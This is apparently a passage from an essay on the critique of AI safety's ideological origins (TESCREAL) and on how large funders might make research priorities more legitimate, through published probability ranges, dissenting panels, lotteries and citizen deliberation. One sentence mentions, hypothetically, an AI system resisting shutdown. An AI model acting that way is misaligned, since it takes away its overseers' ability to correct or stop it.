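Some critics object to the origins of AI safety. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to a cluster of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism that looks forward to limitless growth and longer lives. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and suddenly transform the world, and cosmists want humanity to merge with technology and spread into space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning. Gebru and Torres link the cluster to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

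Bristow and colleagues report that some AI ethics researchers think these influences undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Others, including some outside AI safety, reply that the critics conflate distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe.

The origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Doctors in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with lung cancer, and they were right despite the regime's racial ideology. Similarly, whether an AI system would resist being shut down doesn't depend on the religion or philosophy of the person who first predicted it.

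Where a claim comes from matters when the evidence for it is someone's opinion. Anyone can check an experiment, but a subjective probability is only as good as the judgement behind it. If a community attracts people who already fear AI, ten members who each estimate a 10% risk provide much less evidence than ten independent people giving the same estimate. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both worried about this. A funder should give less weight to agreement within the community but still examine its arguments.

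Origins can also explain why researchers asked some questions and ignored others. The Nazi regime's obsession with the health of the "race" helps explain why it took an interest in tobacco and why its doctors didn't study the harm persecution did to its victims. In AI, people who hope for an immense future have an obvious reason to study extinction first. The study by Ahmed and colleagues, described earlier, makes it plausible that the AI safety community then passed those priorities on to its recruits.

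Tracing a research agenda to somebody's interests isn't yet an objection to it, since every research field, including AI ethics, began that way. The critic also has to show that the omitted questions matter and that researchers wouldn't have corrected the omission on their own.

Critics make a stronger case that an omitted question matters when they appeal to values the funder already holds. The claim that interacting AI systems may account for a quarter of the catastrophic risk is a much better objection than the claim that discrimination matters more than extinction, which only restates the disagreement. If the first claim were true, the funder would have to spend more on interacting systems.

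Good Ventures' decision to stop funding research on digital minds, one of the questions in dispute, counts against the TESCREAL explanation. Transhumanists and longtermists have more reason than almost anyone to care about digital minds, so donors who followed those ideologies should have funded the research early and generously. Moskovitz gave conviction, attention and stress as his reasons for stopping. Ideology may still explain why Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the research.

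The evidence on self-correction is mixed. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves and describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Torres is a leading critic, so the distinction between the first wave and later ones suggests that the field has at least changed. But Cremer and Kemp argued in 2021 that the field still had no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach. Bostrom's two papers defining existential risk together had 1,046 citations, while one of the few alternatives had 24. The citation gap overstates the difference in influence, because Bostrom's papers had been out for 19 and 8 years and the alternative for only three.

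Outside funders have corrected some omissions. Humanity AI brought in foundations with other priorities, and several donors started a consortium on digital minds a year after Good Ventures withdrew. A single funder seems less likely to correct its own omissions if it recruits people who share its priorities and automatically filters out proposals that don't fit them. Critics therefore have a stronger case against particular funders' procedures than against the field as a whole.

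A funder who defines the field narrowly can exclude a question before anyone scores it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, should count as AI safety. They want funders and governments to judge all such work on its merits. A funder who accepted this definition could not reject a proposal on bias as off topic and would have to give another reason. But the broader definition would also make proposals harder to rank, because the three criteria work best on narrow, similar problems.

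### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for funders to publish the probabilities and values behind their rankings, with ranges. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model Thorstad uses with more realistic patterns of risk and tests how much the result depends on each assumption. A funder could use such a model to state whether it expects the danger to pass, an assumption that changed the figure for the jobs programme in the example above from $2 million to $12,500.

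Publishing ranges takes some staff time and may teach applicants what to say. It can also make a guess look like a measurement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warn in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert's probability holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Thorstad put the risk from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%. If there is one chance in a thousand that his reasoning is mistaken and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is about 0.005%, or 250 times his figure, unless he had already allowed for error. A funder who claims enormous benefits should make the same allowance, since an argument about the distant future can easily be wrong. Publishing the figures would let critics dispute them, but the funder would still decide what to do.

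Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that staff miss, and a few dozen reviews would cost almost nothing compared with a $1 billion budget. The choice of reviewers matters more than the number. Cremer and Kemp had more than 20 reviewers for their paper, and Cremer's impression was that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. She was judging people who were criticising her work, but her impression suggests that a funder who picks reviewers from its own community will learn less from them. Reviewers who only advise are also easy to ignore, as Carlsmith's limited response to the superforecasters suggests.

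Setting aside money for people with different views would give them real influence. If a funder with $1 billion let a dissenting panel allocate a tenth of it, the panel would control $100 million, as much as Humanity AI pledged for a year. If returns are logarithmic, the funder would give up about 15% of the gain from doubling its budget, even if the panel's choices achieved nothing. The loss is small because the last $100 million is the least productive. It would be larger if the panel funded harmful work, so the funder might keep a veto over dangerous projects and publish its reasons whenever it used it.

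The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness and Freedom tracks, which have their own evaluators, already resemble this arrangement. Choosing the dissenters is difficult because a funder could pick mild critics, while a panel of committed opponents might spend its money attacking the funder. Asking several universities or civil rights groups to nominate members would reduce the funder's control but not remove it, since somebody still has to choose the groups.

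Lotteries remove personal taste from close decisions. Some public funders, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand, draw lots among applications that meet a basic standard. This would suit AI safety reasonably well, because differences between good proposals are often smaller than the uncertainty about them. In the earlier example of an open call, a lottery among 100 competent applicants would award about eight of the 42 grants to work on the minor question, instead of two.

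A funder that awarded grants by lottery would lose whatever skill it has in choosing successful projects, and it couldn't safely use a lottery for research that might cause harm. A lottery also wouldn't fund work on questions that nobody applies to study. It would be hard to combine with Coefficient Giving's practice of recruiting founders, which leaves no pool of applicants to draw from.

Cremer wants effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies and give ordinary members more control over grants. With several independent funders, one person's mistake would do less harm, but each funder would need its own staff, and grantmakers are already scarce. Member control would also be less democratic than it sounds, because members are no more representative of the public than the movement's donors are.

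Public funding would do the most for legitimacy, since voters can remove a government but not a donor. But it tends to be slow, and future people have no vote. Governments also have their own interests, and one that uses AI to watch its citizens is unlikely to pay generously for research on the harm this does. Private donors would still need to fund research on questions that embarrass the state. The UK's Alignment Project combines government funding with a contribution from OpenAI. Such a mixture brings in more money but leaves some doubt about who sets the priorities.

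Donors could move closer to Kitcher's ideal without waiting for a government. Cremer and Kemp recommend deliberation by ordinary people, and they borrow a definition of an elite as a decision-making group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. A funder could choose a few hundred people at random from several countries, pay them to hear from both safety and ethics researchers, and let them allocate $10 million, which is 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The panel might choose badly, and its members would depend on whichever experts the organisers invited. But funders would learn whether informed members of the public share their priorities, which they and their critics now mostly have to guess.
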